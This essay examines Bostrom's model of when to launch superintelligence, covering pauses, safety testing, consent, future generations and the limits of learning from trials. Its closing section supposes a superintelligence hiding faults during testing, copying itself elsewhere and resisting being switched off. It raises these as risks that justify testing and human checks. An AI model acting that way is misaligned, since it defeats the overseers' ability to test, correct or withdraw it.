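Bostrom's formula is sound, but the model probably exaggerates the harm of short delays because it turns a life expectancy of 40 years into the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year for everyone. The actual death rate is less than 0.8 per cent a year (170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people), because most people are far from old age. With the actual rate, and allowing for its rise as today's population ages, the best delay in the eight-month example becomes roughly ten years.

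### A pause before release

Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do any intellectual work that people can, and then to bring diminishing returns. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once they have it, they can probe it in confinement, add safeguards to it and use its abilities in their own work.

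In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available now, and research reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, and 5 per cent or less after that. The best pause lasts three and a half months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 per cent. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before releasing it fully.

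By the end of the second pause, research has cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 10.5 per cent, so the recommended launch still has about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but in the model the added safety doesn't outweigh the further deaths and lost time.

Bostrom also considers tests that might show how dangerous a system is. He assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even these crude tests improve the expected result, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing increases the average delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans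 when a system fails a test.

He lists many ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, hardware might keep improving until a sudden leap became possible, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead taking extra precautions, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is now a matter of months, which would be too short for most of the pauses in his tables.

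A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that several of these dangers come from a pause that fails, and that a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. This is a fair answer to the fear of secret projects, but a successful pause would also be more likely to become a permanent ban, because the work could not continue anywhere. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

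### A launch date is not a human check

All this is about when to release a system, whereas a human check applies to its individual decisions. A government could release a superintelligence tomorrow and still require a person to approve every drug it designed, or it could wait 20 years and then let the system act alone.

The same reasoning can support a human check. If people could stop a dangerous plan before the system carried it out, the check would reduce the chance of catastrophe and allow an earlier launch. Suppose requiring approval delayed the system's medical benefits by a month. In Bostrom's model, a month's delay reduces life expectancy after a successful launch by about 0.2 percentage points, so the check would be worth having if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than that. It would be useless if overseers approved whatever the system proposed, as people sometimes do with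 target lists.

He treats superintelligence as something that people launch on one date, which he acknowledges is a simplification. Companies might instead give AI systems more freedom over several years, one use at a time. Officials would then face a long series of decisions about human checks, and the early ones would resemble those they already make about taxis and prescriptions.

### Operating on people who have not agreed

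A heart patient agrees to her operation, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement with a similar demand in late 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that they wanted a prohibition until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe.

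On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient can use an analysis of her options and still make the final decision herself. People can likewise study the consequences of launching superintelligence without settling who should decide. That answers the charge that he wants planners to choose for everyone. But the comparison with surgery is weaker than it looked, because people who object to the launch will be affected by it anyway. Majority consent would reduce this problem but not remove it.

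Häggström also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want. He predicts that an average person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and someone with a fatal illness might choose differently. Bostrom allows for people's concern for others, but argues that a grandmother's wish to protect her grandchildren by waiting might roughly balance their wish to save her by hurrying. This argument covers concern for living relatives but not the simple desire for humanity to continue, which Bostrom said he had set aside.

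Even among people who care only about their own lives, the best choice depends on age. Suppose a launch carries a 40 per cent risk of death and would add 20 years to each person's life if it succeeded. It would raise an 80-year-old's expected remaining years from 8 to 16.8 but lower a 20-year-old's from 60 to 48. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. On Johann Frick's approach, which compares individual complaints, the 20-year-old in this example has the stronger complaint.

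Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. His first calculation would then favour killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since that gives an average of 42 years per person. The reader thought almost everyone would find this horrifying, and that extinction would be even worse because it would leave no survivors to have children.

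Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the calculation leaves out. He added that there might be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technological progress continue. This is close to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which doesn't clearly help him. By Foot's test, ageing is a fatal sequence already under way, while a company that launched a lethal superintelligence would start a new one.

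Another complaint on the forum was that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by helping a few powerful people enslave the rest. The medicine that extended good lives could also extend the lives of the enslaved. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's first calculation would fall from 97 per cent to just under 49 per cent.

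### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only people alive today and says so in his subtitle. Häggström calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. Bostrom told readers that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse the view that only people alive today count, but thought it might be part of a more plausible one. Oliver Habryka, a critic on the forum, replied that the paper often drops the restriction, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification. Habryka is right about that sentence, and a reader who saw only the conclusion could easily take it as advice.

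Habryka also argued that earlier generations who followed this reasoning would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom's first calculation would have justified the gamble only if the chance of success was at least 1 in 35, and no alchemist had odds that good. But an alchemist who wrongly believed he did could have used the calculation to justify risking the existence of everyone who has lived since.

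Giving future people even a little weight makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case where the best delay had been eight months, it rose to 11 years. The risk of extinction fell from 20 per cent to about 6, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The average loss exceeds a century only because the model expects survivors to live for so long.

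In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that for someone who counts all possible future lives equally, safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies by one second would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last for one billion years, cutting its risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years.

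The two papers are compatible. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, and in 2026 he worked out that case in detail. Both sides can therefore cite him, as long as they say whose lives they are counting.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a less extreme reason for treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths. Extinction would also destroy humanity's history, heritage and possible future. When an individual dies, her children and others can carry on some of what she valued, but nobody could after extinction.

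*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* objects that the argument for preventing an asteroid strike doesn't carry over directly to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone could also prevent any later civilisation, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build one. A utilitarian who valued the machines' lives as much as human ones would then have much less reason to delay AI. But nobody knows whether such machines would experience anything, and most people who fear extinction want human beings to survive.

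Whether a long delay is worthwhile can depend on whose lives are counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a delay that could last decades, and concedes that this would forgo benefits. Suppose a 20-year delay removed a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Among people alive today, it would prevent about 820 million deaths on average. If superintelligence would otherwise have stopped people dying as soon as it arrived, the delay would also lead to about 1.2 billion deaths at the present rate. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore prefer a shorter wait, but giving substantial weight to later generations would justify the full 20 years.

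### One trial, with everyone in it

Drug regulators and road authorities can learn from mistakes that most people survive. The FDA learned about thalidomide from patients in Europe, and researchers learned about the heart-rhythm drugs by comparing patients who took them with a placebo group. If a superintelligence could affect the whole world, no country could watch from a safe distance while another tried it, and no untreated group would exist for comparison.

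A good record over many trials would also not be available before the most important decision. Waymo can keep adding miles until researchers can compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers, but if launching a superintelligence killed everyone, there could be no further trials. Experience with weaker systems would help, but a superintelligence might be able to do things that none of them could, including hiding a fault during testing.

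The critics' claim that wrongful approval corrects itself holds only if people survive the mistake and can still correct it. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways after the company's first correction failed, but a company might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence that resisted, had copied itself elsewhere or controlled services that people needed to stay alive.

These differences would emerge gradually if AI developed gradually. A system that one hospital can switch off is still much like a drug or a taxi, and officials can try it with a few patients and compare the results. They lose that option once the system can spread beyond the trial or prevent people from stopping it, so they need to test for those abilities before they remove the human checks.
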